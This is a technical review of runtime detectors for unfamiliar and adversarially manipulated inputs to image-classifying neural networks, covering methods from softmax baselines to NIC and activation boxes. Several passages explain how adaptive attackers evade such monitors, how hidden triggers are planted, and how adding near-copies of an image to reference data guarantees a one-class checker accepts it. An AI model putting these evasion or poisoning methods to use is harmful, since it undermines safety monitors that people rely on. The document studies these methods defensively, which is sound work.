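The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' theorem turns densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms form a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is how a network's final layer computes a logit. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. Because the canceled term is the one that grows as an input moves away from every class, softmax confidence can stay high even for inputs far from all of them.

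If a single feature has variance 1 within each of two equally common classes centred on −2 and 2, a point at 2 has a 99.97% probability of belonging to the second class and is at distance 0 from that class's centre. For a point at 10, the probability is even closer to 100%, but the squared distance is 64, while 99% of points from the class would have a squared distance below 6.6.

This argument does not prove that a trained network's features are Gaussian, because other feature distributions can also produce a good softmax classifier. As indirect evidence that they are, Lee and colleagues reported that assigning each image to the nearest class mean by this distance was about as accurate as the network's own softmax.

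### Which parts needed anomalies

Lee and colleagues estimated the means and the covariance from good data alone, but they tuned two refinements using anomalies as well. The first shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the anomaly score, because the score tends to fall more for good images than for strange ones. The second takes a weighted sum of the distances at several layers. They chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 good images and 1,000 images from the same collection as the test anomalies.

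Their main rival was ODIN, a method by Liang, Li and Srikant that improves on the softmax baseline. It also nudges the pixels, and it divides the logits by a large "temperature", often 1,000, before applying softmax. The score then depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an ordinary softmax confidence of 93.6%, while 10, 9 and 0 give only 73% because the top two are close. ODIN scores the second set higher, since 10 is 3.7 above its average and 4 is only 2.3 above, so it no longer treats closeness between two known classes as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

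The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for a network called ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the anomalies.

| Anomaly score | Tuned on anomalies | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | No | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | Yes | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Distance at the last hidden layer | No | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| Same, with nudged pixels | Yes | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Distances at several layers | Yes | 8.6% | 0.984 |
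| Several layers and nudged pixels | Yes | 3.6% | 0.991 |

Most of the well-known result comes from the tuned parts. The version that needs only good data beats the baseline, but it accepts nearly half of the house-number images.

Lee and colleagues knew that engineers may have no anomalies to tune on, so they repeated the tuning with good images that they had manipulated by a simple attack. The full method still beat ODIN and the baseline under the same restriction. But for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the FPR95 on house numbers went from 8.1% to 58.1%. Their claim that the method keeps its performance without real anomalies holds for some of the pairs they tested and fails badly for this one. (They also used the score to detect manipulated images, a task for which others built NIC, a checker that fits one-class models to several layers.)

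### Moving to an earlier layer

Lee and colleagues had noticed that some earlier layers separated anomalies better than the last one. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues based a checker on that observation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019).

Training pushes the last hidden layer to separate the classes and does not reward it for keeping other information. The ideal feature vector for the class "car" is the same for a red car in sun and a blue car in shade. An early layer still retains these details, so unusual texture or lighting shows in its output. In Abdelzad and colleagues' plots, the last hidden layer split CIFAR-10 into ten small clusters and put the anomalies in one large separate cluster, but adding a second set of anomalies made the plot much messier. At a well-chosen earlier layer, all the normal images formed one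 cluster, which suits a one-class boundary.

Abdelzad and colleagues' checker is a one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and ν = 0.001. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, for each filter. These maps contain far too much data for a support vector machine, so the team averaged the absolute values in each map, which reduces a layer with 64 filters to a vector of 64 numbers.

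To choose the layer, Abdelzad and colleagues fitted a support vector machine at every candidate layer, tested each one on the network's test images and a set of anomalies, and kept the layer with the fewest detection errors. The anomalies were therefore used to choose the layer, though not to fit the boundary. Abdelzad and colleagues argued that this does little harm, because four different sets of anomalies all led to the same choice in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the thirteenth residual layer (residual layers are a ResNet's building blocks). For VGG16 they chose the second convolutional layer. "Early" describes the VGG16 layer better than the ResNet one, because the thirteenth residual layer is past the middle of that 44-layer network if each residual layer contains the usual two convolutions.

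When the ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet supplied the anomalies, the early-layer method had an FPR95 of 7.9%, against 19.9% for ODIN, 36.2% for softmax and 68.4% for Lee and colleagues' distance at a single late layer. The method also caught all random noise, on which softmax could fail completely. For a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100, the softmax AUROC on one kind of noise was 0.12, so the network was usually more confident about noise than about photographs. The early layer had no clear advantage on the hardest pairing, VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet as the anomalies, where it accepted 51.9% of the anomalies and ODIN accepted 50.7%.

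### A detector at every layer

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a flaw in this kind of test. Researchers have to shrink most anomaly images to 32 by 32 pixels, and the usual method, linear interpolation, leaves jagged artefacts. A checker can score well by detecting these artefacts. Wang and colleagues shrank the images with a better method, Lanczos interpolation, and retested the early-layer checker. For VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the checker's FPR95 on LSUN, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, was 62.4%, compared with the 8.8% that Abdelzad and colleagues had reported.

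The artefacts probably explain only part of the rise. The rate also rose, from 8.5% to 23.5%, on house numbers, which already come at 32 by 32 pixels. Wang and colleagues had trained their own network and used a different anomaly collection, iSUN, to choose the layer. iSUN consists of complex scenes, so the chosen layer may have been poorly suited to simpler anomalies.

Wang and colleagues' own method, LA-OOD, fits a one-class support vector machine at every layer instead of choosing one layer. It averages each feature map and rescales each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The final score is the highest anomaly score from any layer, so one layer is enough to raise an alarm. To set the kernel constant γ without real anomalies, they generated artificial ones by shifting points at the edge of the training data outwards.

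They also measured each layer of VGG16 separately, on a mixture of scenes, objects, textures, house numbers and plain colours. The table gives the AUROC for some of the 13 detectors.

| Detector | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.602 | 0.519 |
| Layer 3 | 0.896 | 0.837 |
| Layer 9 | 0.660 | 0.724 |
| Layer 12 | 0.892 | 0.378 |
| Layer 13 | 0.916 | 0.735 |
| Highest score of all 13 | 0.937 | 0.853 |

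Performance varied irregularly with depth, and layer 12 was good in one network but worse than chance in the other. The best layer also depended on the type of anomaly. With the network trained on CIFAR-10, layer 5 was best for house numbers and the last layer was best for scenes. Early detectors responded to colour and texture, while late ones responded to objects and whole scenes.

LA-OOD had the best average AROC for all six combinations of network and training set. For VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 25.5%, compared with 35.4% for the early-layer checker, 41.0% for ODIN and 45.9% for softmax. The gains came mostly from simple anomalies, such as textures and plain colours. On scenes, LA-OOD often did worse than plain softmax. With DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it accepted 72.6% of the scenes, compared with 62.6% for softmax. This matters for driving because an unknown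 object in a busy street is more like the scenes, while a broken camera that outputs one flat colour is more like the simple anomalies.

Taking the highest score increases false alarms. If each of 13 detectors independently rejected 1% of good images, together they would reject about 12%. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold on the combined score. LA-OOD also fine-tunes the monitored network along with the detectors, to make the good data easier to enclose. This changes the network its developers tested, so they have to validate it again for use in the vehicle.

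### Guarding a camera in a control loop

The networks discussed so far are all classifiers. A network that estimates an angle or a position has no softmax, so its checker needs other inputs. *SAFE-OCC* (Pulsipher, Coutinho and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in industrial process control, where a camera and a network can replace the operator who watches a flame or a flow of polymer. A broken thermometer usually sends an error signal, but a vision network that fails sends a wrong number, and the controller acts on it.

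Their method takes the feature maps of one convolutional layer and reduces each map to a single number. This can be the map's largest value, its average, or a summary from two-dimensional principal component analysis, which keeps the direction in which the training maps vary most. The method then rescales the numbers, shortens the list further if necessary, and fits a one-class support vector machine to them. Pulsipher and colleagues expected it to raise fewer alarms than a separately trained autoencoder about changes that do not affect the monitored network's predictions, because it uses that network's own features.

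They tested it on a simulated pendulum. The network estimated the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle from an image, and they measured the error as the distance between the true and estimated pairs. An error of 0.024 is roughly 1.4 degrees, and 0.165 is about 9 degrees. The table gives results for a network trained only on clean images, with one checker on its first convolutional block and another on its last.

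| Change to the image | Mean error | Flagged at first block | Flagged at last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Blur | 0.165 | 100% | 0% |
| Noise | 0.598 | 100% | 100% |
| Shifted camera | 0.750 | 74.9% | 96.4% |
| Splattered lens | 0.890 | 100% | 100% |
| Blocked view | 1.092 | 74.6% | 100% |
| Fog | 1.141 | 100% | 100% |

The row for blur shows why choosing a layer is hard. Blur removes the fine edges that the first block picks up, but the pendulum keeps roughly the same shape, so the last block's features hardly change. The lack of an alarm at the last block is partly justified, because blur did the least damage of the six changes, but the error was still seven times the normal one. When a late layer raises no alarm, the network may have handled the change correctly, or it may have mapped something strange onto familiar features, and the score alone is not enough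 to tell which.

Pulsipher and colleagues recommended running both checkers and raising an alarm if either flags the image. For the network in the table, this would catch every blurred, noisy, splattered, blocked or foggy image. It worked less well for a network whose training images included fog. That network had an error of 0.382 on noisy images, but the first-block checker flagged 1.3% of them and the last-block checker 39.1%, so at least 59% passed both. Training on fog had probably widened the range of features that counted as normal. Pulsipher and colleagues had also picked the two checkers after comparing many versions on the same six image changes, so anomalies again influenced the choice of layer.

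The first row shows that a small ν does not guarantee an equally low false alarm rate on new images. Pulsipher and colleagues set ν to 0.0001, which leaves none of the roughly 5,400 training images outside the boundary, but the false alarm rates on new clean images were 1.4% and 2.7%.

In a second simulation, a controller balanced a pole on a moving cart using only the network's estimate of the pole's angle. The training images included fog. When fog appeared after 150 time steps, the controller kept the pole up and the checker, fitted to the last block, raised no alarm. When splatter or a blocked view appeared instead, the checker raised an alarm and the pole fell. The alarm was not connected to anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether it came early enough to prevent the fall. The experiment had only four runs, and Pulsipher and colleagues did not compare their checker with any other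 detector.

### Where these methods stand

The softmax baseline, the oldest and simplest of these scores, has held up best. The 2021 survey called it "nontrivial to surpass", and *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) still listed softmax, ODIN and Lee and colleagues' distance as the three state-of-the-art detectors to compare against. Rankings among the three vary between studies. Lee and colleagues' distance beat ODIN in every pairing they tested, but Abdelzad and colleagues, who applied the distance at one layer, sometimes found it worse than plain softmax.

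Nearly all of these comparisons also take their anomalies from unrelated collections of small photographs, so they don't show which checker catches the most errors.

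## Manipulated images and attackers who adapt, 2017 to 2026

The anomalies in those comparisons were ordinary photographs that nobody had designed to deceive a network. To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an image that the network classifies correctly and changes it slightly until the network gets it wrong. The attacker usually uses the network's gradients to find which pixels matter.

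There are several ways to measure the size of the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L0 distance is the number of pixels changed. Adding 4/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image gives an L∞ distance of 0.016 and an L2 distance of 0.87. Turning one white pixel black gives an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 1.73, but an L0 distance of only 1. A change that is small by one measure can therefore be large by another, and some checkers catch slight changes to many pixels but miss large changes to a few, or the reverse.

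### The case for clean images alone

One way to detect manipulated images is to train a second classifier on normal and manipulated ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a detector of this type that caught 99% of the images made by two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of the manipulated images and wrongly rejected 28% of the normal ones.

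Meng and Chen (2017) argued in *MagNet* that a detector should learn only what normal images look like, so that it is not tied to any one attack. They assumed that natural images fill only a thin region, or manifold, of the space of all possible pixel grids. A manipulation will probably push an image off this manifold, whatever the attack, and a one-class checker can measure how far.

MagNet does this with autoencoders trained on clean images. One kind of detector uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score. Very small manipulations barely affect this error, so a second kind also uses the monitored network. It has the network classify both the image and the autoencoder's copy, then compares the two lists of class probabilities, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

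JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the two lists of probabilities agree and at most 0.69. If a clean image gets probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 and its copy gets 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.003. If a manipulated image gets 0.90 and 0.10 but its copy gets 0.20 and 0.80, the divergence is 0.28, because the copy has lost part of the manipulation and the network no longer gives the wrong answer. MagNet also uses this effect to repair images. When an image passes the detectors, the network classifies an autoencoder's copy of it instead of the original.

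Meng and Chen first tested attackers who knew the network but not the defence. On handwritten digits, the system rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of the manipulated images from nine of ten attacks. When the attacker also knew the autoencoder's parameters, accuracy fell to zero. Meng and Chen expected this, because a network with a checker attached is a larger network that an attacker can target with the same methods. They proposed training several different autoencoders and picking one at random at run time. That raised accuracy to 80% against an attacker who knew everything about the defence except its parameters.

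Later tests undermined both results. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examined attacks that keep the total size of the pixel changes small. According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet was less effective against these attacks even though the attacker did not know it was there. A checker that is independent of the attack should work equally well whichever measure of change the attacker keeps small. Carlini and Wagner's *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) examined the setting in which MagNet's parameters are hidden from the attacker and concluded that MagNet is not robust there either.

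### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors from seven papers set the pattern for later evaluations. It tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who does not know about the detector, one who knows how it works but not its trained parameters, and one who knows everything about it. The last two are adaptive. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective against the unaware attacker than their designers had believed. Five added no protection against the fully informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as digits.

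One of the ten was a density estimate on the last hidden layer, which Feinman and colleagues had proposed. If the network assigns image x to class t, the detector compares its feature vector f(x) with those of the n training images in that class:

density(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²/σ²)

The method rejects x if the density is too low. This density is close to the score of a one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, except that every training image has the same weight. On CIFAR-10 the method failed even against the unaware attacker, because 80% of the manipulated images had a higher density than the originals. The manipulation had moved their features to where images of the wrong class normally lie, so the checker scored them as typical of that class.

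The density estimate worked better on digits. It caught the unaware attacker's images, and the fully informed attacker could evade it only by raising the average L2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. Hiding the reference data did not help, because an attacker who estimated the density from a separate 5% of the training data needed no larger change.

Testing on digits can also make a detector look better than it is. Another of the ten detectors looked for unusual variation in directions in which normal images hardly vary, and it caught manipulated digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of the digit images, which are almost always black. Typical attacks change these borders slightly, and an attacker can avoid detection by leaving them unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the same test found no difference between clean and manipulated images.

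A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence that a checker is strong, because the attack itself may be flawed. One detector measured how much a network's answer varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. It caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack because of a numerical problem in the attack, but a redesigned attack defeated it.

### NIC: checking every layer and every step between layers

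*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) took the one-class approach much further. It started from two ways an attack can disturb a network. The attack can change which neurons are active (have nonzero output), so that an unusual set of neurons in one layer activates an unusual set in the next. Or it can keep the same neurons active but change their output values.

To catch changed values, Ma and colleagues fitted a one-class support vector machine to each layer's activations on clean training images. Catching changes between layers was harder because two consecutive layers can have too many activations to fit a detector to them directly. One of their networks had a layer with 802,816 neurons. They instead froze the original network, attached a small softmax classifier to each layer, and trained it to predict the class from that layer's features. For ten classes, the predictions at two consecutive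 layers form a list of only 20 numbers. They fitted another one-class support vector machine to these lists to learn which pairs of predictions occur on clean images.

Suppose a network distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. An early layer might detect wings, teeth and fur, and a later layer might detect the number of legs. The prediction may reasonably change from bat to bird between these layers, since both animals have wings, but a change from dog to bird would be suspicious.

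Each of these support vector machines estimates how well the image fits the clean data. A network with ten layers gives ten estimates for the values and nine for the steps between layers. A final one-class support vector machine takes all 19 and accepts or rejects the image. NIC needs no manipulated images for fitting and leaves the monitored network unchanged.

Ma and colleagues tested 11 attacks on 13 networks, with 100 manipulated images for each attack and network. NIC caught every manipulated digit and over 90% of the manipulated images on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it caught at least 89%, and over 90% in nearly every case. The false alarm rate was between 2.5% and 4.2% on the smaller collections. On ImageNet it ranged from 7.2% to 15.9%, although the paper's summary gives it as less than 15%. At the ImageNet rates, NIC would raise two to five false alarms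 a second on a vehicle camera that processes 30 images a second. NIC added less than 10% to the running time of small networks and less than 30% on ImageNet.

The table shows why NIC needs both kinds of detector. It gives the share of manipulated images caught on one CIFAR-10 network, with false alarms in the last row.

| Attack | Steps between layers only | Values only | NIC | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
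| Small change to every pixel, in one step | 52% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Smallest L2 change that fools the network | 69% | 78% | 91% | 87% |
| Large changes to a few pixels | 94% | 58% | 94% | 72% |
| False alarms | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.4% |

The choice of kernel mattered even more. On digits, NIC with a Gaussian kernel caught every manipulated image, but with a linear kernel, whose boundary is open, it caught only 22% of the images from the simplest attack.

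### NIC's own adaptive test

None of those attackers knew about NIC. Ma and colleagues also designed an attack that assumes full knowledge of the system. It searches for an image that the network misclassifies but whose activations and layer-by-layer predictions stay close to those of the original image. To make this attack harder, they applied random transformations to the activations, fitted several detectors and took a majority vote among three of them.

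The attack failed on every image when its main setting was limited to the usual range. Without the limit, it succeeded 97% of the time on digits and CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues emphasise that, for digits, the attacker had to make changes 1.4 times larger on average and spend 1,200 times longer constructing them. The two figures seem to have different baselines. The average L2 change was 3.98, 1.4 times the 2.80 needed against a rival detector called feature squeezing. The time rose from about one second with no detector to about 420 seconds with one NIC detector and 1,200 with three.

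An attack that takes twenty minutes on a desktop computer would deter someone who has to respond to live video, but not someone who prepares an image or a sticker in advance. The larger image changes needed to evade NIC are a better defence, because Ma and colleagues report that people could no longer recognise many of the digits that evaded it. However, they designed the attack themselves, and a better one might need smaller changes.

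### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Researchers had turned to detection partly because manipulated images were so hard to classify correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two problems are closely linked.

A network and its checker can be treated as one system. The system is robust at distance ε on a clean image x if it accepts x and classifies it correctly, and if it rejects or correctly classifies each altered version within ε of x. Tramèr showed that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly classifies every altered version within ε/2 of x.

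The new classifier runs the original system on an image x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the classifier uses the system's answer. If the system rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and uses the system's answer for that image.

To see why this works, suppose that x̂ is an altered version within ε/2 of x. The search always finds something, because x itself is close enough and the system accepts it. Call whatever the search finds x′. The distance from x to x′ cannot be more than the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′:

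d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system accepted x′, and x′ is within ε of x. Since the system is robust on x, its answer for x′ must be correct. The same reasoning covers the case in which the system accepts x̂ straight away. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The theorem gives a way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. For each of 14 published detectors, Tramèr calculated the accuracy the system would need, counting the rejection of a manipulated image as correct. For 12 of them, this accuracy was higher than the best robust classifiers achieved against changes half as large. The table shows two detectors already described, with the size of changes measured by L∞ distance.

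| Detector and data | Size of change | Implied accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| NIC, ImageNet | 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |

Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, or their tests were too weak. Tramèr thought weak tests more likely, since most used a few fixed attacks, though some included adaptive ones, and stronger attacks had already broken several of the detectors. In one detector's reported results on digits, the attacker could make changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Changes that large can turn a 3 into an 8, so the attack in the test must have been far from the strongest possible.

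The theorem does not rule out useful detectors. The search in the new classifier would take far too long on a real network, so a strong detector might exist without giving anyone a practical robust classifier. Tramèr thinks this possibility is unlikely to help much, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. The factor of two is also a real advantage for detection. Finally, the proof only works for distances that obey the inequality above. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not obey it.

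### Training for robustness

To make a checker accept a bad image, an attacker must lower the image's anomaly score. If a change of size 1 in the image can move the score by at most K, a change of size ε can lower it by at most Kε. An image that scores more than Kε above the threshold therefore stays rejected after any change of size ε or less. When the score is the distance to the nearest reference image, measured on raw pixels, K is 1. With a threshold of 5, an image that scores 10 then stays rejected unless the attacker changes it by at least 5.

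Pixel distance is a poor basis for a checker because two images of the same runway, taken from slightly different positions, can be far apart. Feature vectors are more useful, but the network that produces them can magnify small changes in the image. If the magnification factor K is 100, a change of 0.05 is enough to cancel the same lead of 5. One-class training on clean images isn't designed to keep K small.

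Adversarial training is meant to reduce this sensitivity. Developers search for the most harmful small change to each training image and train the network on the altered version with the correct label. Tramèr calls it the only empirical defence that has stood the test of time. But the best CIFAR-10 classifier in his comparison that used no additional data classified only about 79% of images correctly under changes of up to 4/255.

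Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a robust classifier can be turned into a checker. The checker searches within ε/2 of each new image for any image that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the new image if it finds one. If a manipulated image within ε of the original passed this test with a wrong label, the classifier would give that label to everything within ε/2 of the manipulated image, including the midpoint between it and the original. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of the original, where a robust classifier gives the correct label, so no such image can pass.

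Some networks come with a mathematical guarantee that their answer stays the same within a given distance of an image. This guarantee can replace the search, and it holds against every attacker who stays within that distance, including those who adapt. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had guaranteed correct answers for 39% of images under changes of up to 4/255, and a detector had guarantees for 37% under changes twice as large. These figures are consistent with the factor of two, but both percentages are far too low for use in a vehicle.

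### Stickers and hidden triggers

Attackers outside the laboratory are more likely to put something in front of the camera than to alter the image's pixels. Schotschneider and colleagues note that printed patches have fooled object detectors, traffic sign recognition and networks that steer a car. Only four of the 16 monitoring methods in their 2025 overview are meant to detect manipulated inputs. One of these, which monitors changes in the softmax output, was tested on both physical and digital manipulations.

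An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger in the network itself by retraining part of it so that any image containing a certain small pattern gets a label the attacker chose. The network works normally on images without the pattern, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem.

NIC caught all the images with triggers in tests on two digit networks and a face recognition network. In the face network, layer 17 still gave the right person a probability of 87%, but layer 18 gave a different person 93%. Such a jump never occurs on clean images, so the detector for that pair of layers could flag it. Feature squeezing caught between 67% and 82% of the trigger images. NIC also caught every image with simulated dirt on the lens, changed lighting or an added rectangle.

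These results are encouraging, but the attackers did not adapt to the detector, and Ma and colleagues added all the patterns digitally. They did not test printed patches separately because they expected patches and triggers to look the same to a detector. NIC also cannot distinguish a network that contains a hidden trigger from one that is easy to fool, so engineers cannot determine from an alarm whether they need to replace the network.

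### Poisoned reference data

An attacker who can add images to the reference data may not need to evade the checker. The effect of the accidental contamination described earlier depended on where the bad images happened to lie, but an attacker can choose where to place them.

A one-class support vector machine with 1,000 reference images and ν = 0.01 can leave at most ten of them outside its boundary. Identical copies of an image lie at the same point, so either all of them are outside or none are. Anyone who can add eleven copies of an image to the reference data can therefore guarantee that the checker accepts it, however strange it is. Deleting exact duplicates is not enough, because at least one of eleven near-copies must still be accepted, and the others score almost the same.

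Raising ν to 0.05 only increases the number of copies needed to 51. Controlling where the reference data comes from is safer, though this is harder when engineers keep refitting the checker on images from vehicles in service than when the training set is fixed.

### Recent detectors

In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, Yousefi and Debroy (2026) studied a setting where the reference data comes from live operation. A camera device runs the first layers of a network and sends the features over a wireless link to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker on the link can alter the features. Their checker learns what normal features look like during an initial period that Yousefi and Debroy assume is free of attacks. If an attacker is already active during that period, the altered features become part of the reference data.

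The checker uses a variational autoencoder trained against artificial anomalies, which it generates by disturbing its own compressed descriptions of good data. A one-class support vector machine then classifies each input using four numbers: the reconstruction error, the shift in the compressed description, and the median and spread of the errors in individual features. The median and spread are included because radio interference produces a few very large errors, which hardly change either number. If five features have errors of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 50, the mean is 11.6, but the median is 2 and the spread, measured as the median distance from that median, is 1. An attack that disturbs most of the features would change both the median and the spread.

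The table gives the AUROC at one strong setting of the attack.

| Network and layer sent | Moderate noise | Severe noise | Extreme noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 0.916 | 0.953 | 0.705 |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 0.770 | 0.567 | 0.527 |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 0.815 | 0.555 | 0.465 |
| MobileNet, layer 40 | 0.830 | 0.981 | 0.943 |

Severe noise alone brought the checker close to chance for two of the four. The good results at AlexNet's layer 3 are partly due to a crude attack. The attack succeeded 83% of the time even at a strength of zero, when the attacker only passed the features through an autoencoder, so the autoencoder must have distorted them badly. The rise for MobileNet between moderate and severe noise suggests that individual figures in the table are not very stable. Yousefi and Debroy assumed that the attacker could neither access nor query the checker, so the attack was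 not adaptive.

Other recent work follows the path of information through the network, as NIC did. CIGA (2024) identifies the neurons that matter most for a prediction and fits one-class classifiers to the connections between them. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares CIGA with its own detector on CIFAR-10. Depending on the attack, CIGA caught between 90.0% and 99.5% of manipulated images, and NeuroTrace caught between 98.3% and 99.8%. NeuroTrace is not a one-class checker, because it learns from manipulated images as well as clean ones, but its accuracy was still at least 96.7% on attacks outside its training set.

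The attacks in this comparison could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, about 19 times the 4/255 in Tramèr's comparison for NIC, and changes that large are easier to detect. Recording the path of a single image through a small network took 16 seconds or more, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle. None of the attacks was adaptive, and Ben Hmida and colleagues say a crucial next step is an attack that targets both the network and the detector.

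## Recording which activations good data produces, 2018 to 2024

Engineers who verify software try to prove that a program never reaches a dangerous state. A program usually has too many possible states to list, so they enclose all the states it can reach in a simple shape, called an abstraction, and prove that nothing inside the shape is dangerous. From 2018, researchers with this background used the same idea to build checkers for neural networks. Such a checker stores a simple description of the network's activations on the reference data and rejects any input whose activations fall outside it. The basic versions only accept or reject an input, and some properties of that decision can be proved.

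### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. In a ReLU layer, a neuron is on (1) if its output is positive and off (0) if it is zero, so the layer's output becomes a pattern such as 0110. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and stored, for each class, the patterns of the images it classified correctly. At run time, the checker raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class. In their illustration, a network labels a scooter as a car, and the checker raises an alarm because no car in the training data produced the scooter's pattern.

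A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so they must be stored compactly. Cheng and colleagues used a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that checks one neuron at a time and merges branches that lead to the same answers. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. But the diagram can grow so large that the practical limit is around 200 neurons. For larger layers, they kept only the neurons with the most influence on the class's logit.

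New images seldom reproduce a stored pattern exactly, so the checker also accepts patterns within a set Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ, and the largest distance accepted is the tolerance. If the stored pattern is 001, a tolerance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, each stored pattern adds up to 40 other patterns at a tolerance of 1 and up to 820 at a tolerance of 2.

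Cheng and colleagues tested the checker on a digit network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. Their figures work out as follows.

| Tolerance | Errors flagged | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 6.9% | 11% |
| 1 | 37% | 1.6% | 22% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.4% | 32% |

The test images were ordinary digits, so the test measured how well the method detects in-distribution errors, although Schotschneider and colleagues list it as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Catching any of these errors with good data alone is useful, but softmax confidence probably catches them better. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.82, while Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline reached 0.97 for misclassified digits on a different network. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

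They also tried German traffic signs, using a stop-sign checker that monitored 21 of a layer's 84 neurons. At a tolerance of 0, it flagged 33% of the images, far too many. At a tolerance of 3, it flagged 4.6%, and the network had misclassified 54.5% of those. The published percentages are all consistent with a set of only 240 images. With a set of that size, widening the tolerance would have cut false alarms from 71 to 5 while reducing the number of errors caught only from 8 to 6. That is a much better trade-off than on the digits, but it is based on only a handful of errors. Choosing the tolerance also requires labelled validation images, including some the network gets wrong, so this step uses more than good data.

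Cheng and colleagues argued that safety authorities could certify such a checker more easily than a statistical one, because it raises an alarm only when no correctly classified training image of that class produced a similar pattern. However, the network often classifies an image correctly despite a new pattern. Even at a tolerance of 2, about two thirds of the alarms on digits were for correct predictions.

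### From patterns to boxes

An on/off pattern treats an output of 0.01 and an output of 50 alike. A box keeps more information by storing the smallest and largest value each neuron took on the reference data. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), two papers introduced this idea independently at about the same time. One of them used it in a safety proof. Describing every possible road image mathematically is very hard, but a verifier can prove that a network's later layers never give a dangerous output as long as the values entering them stay inside a certain box. The checker then tests that condition while the vehicle is driving.

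Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, developed the version that most later work builds on. For each class, they collect a layer's feature vectors for the correctly classified training images. They group these vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places each vector in the cluster with the nearest centre, and add clusters until another one brings little improvement. Each cluster gets its own box. At run time, the checker accepts an image if its feature vector lies inside at least one of the predicted class's boxes. If the checker monitors several layers, the image must pass this check at every layer.

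One box may not be enough, because a box ignores correlation between features. In the earlier example of two features that nearly always rise and fall together, a box from −3 to 3 on each axis accepts (2, −2) as well as (2, 2).

Clustering the data first lets the boxes capture some of the correlation. Suppose k-means splits the data along the diagonal into three groups, whose boxes run from −3 to 0, from −1.3 to 1.3 and from 0 to 3 on both axes. The point (2, 2) lies in the last box, but no box contains (2, −2), so the checker now rejects that point. Some unusual points still pass, such as (2.5, 0.5), whose squared Mahalanobis distance of 22 is above the earlier limit of 9.21. Using more, smaller boxes would exclude it too, but if every reference point had its own box, the checker would memorise the reference data and reject nearly everything new.

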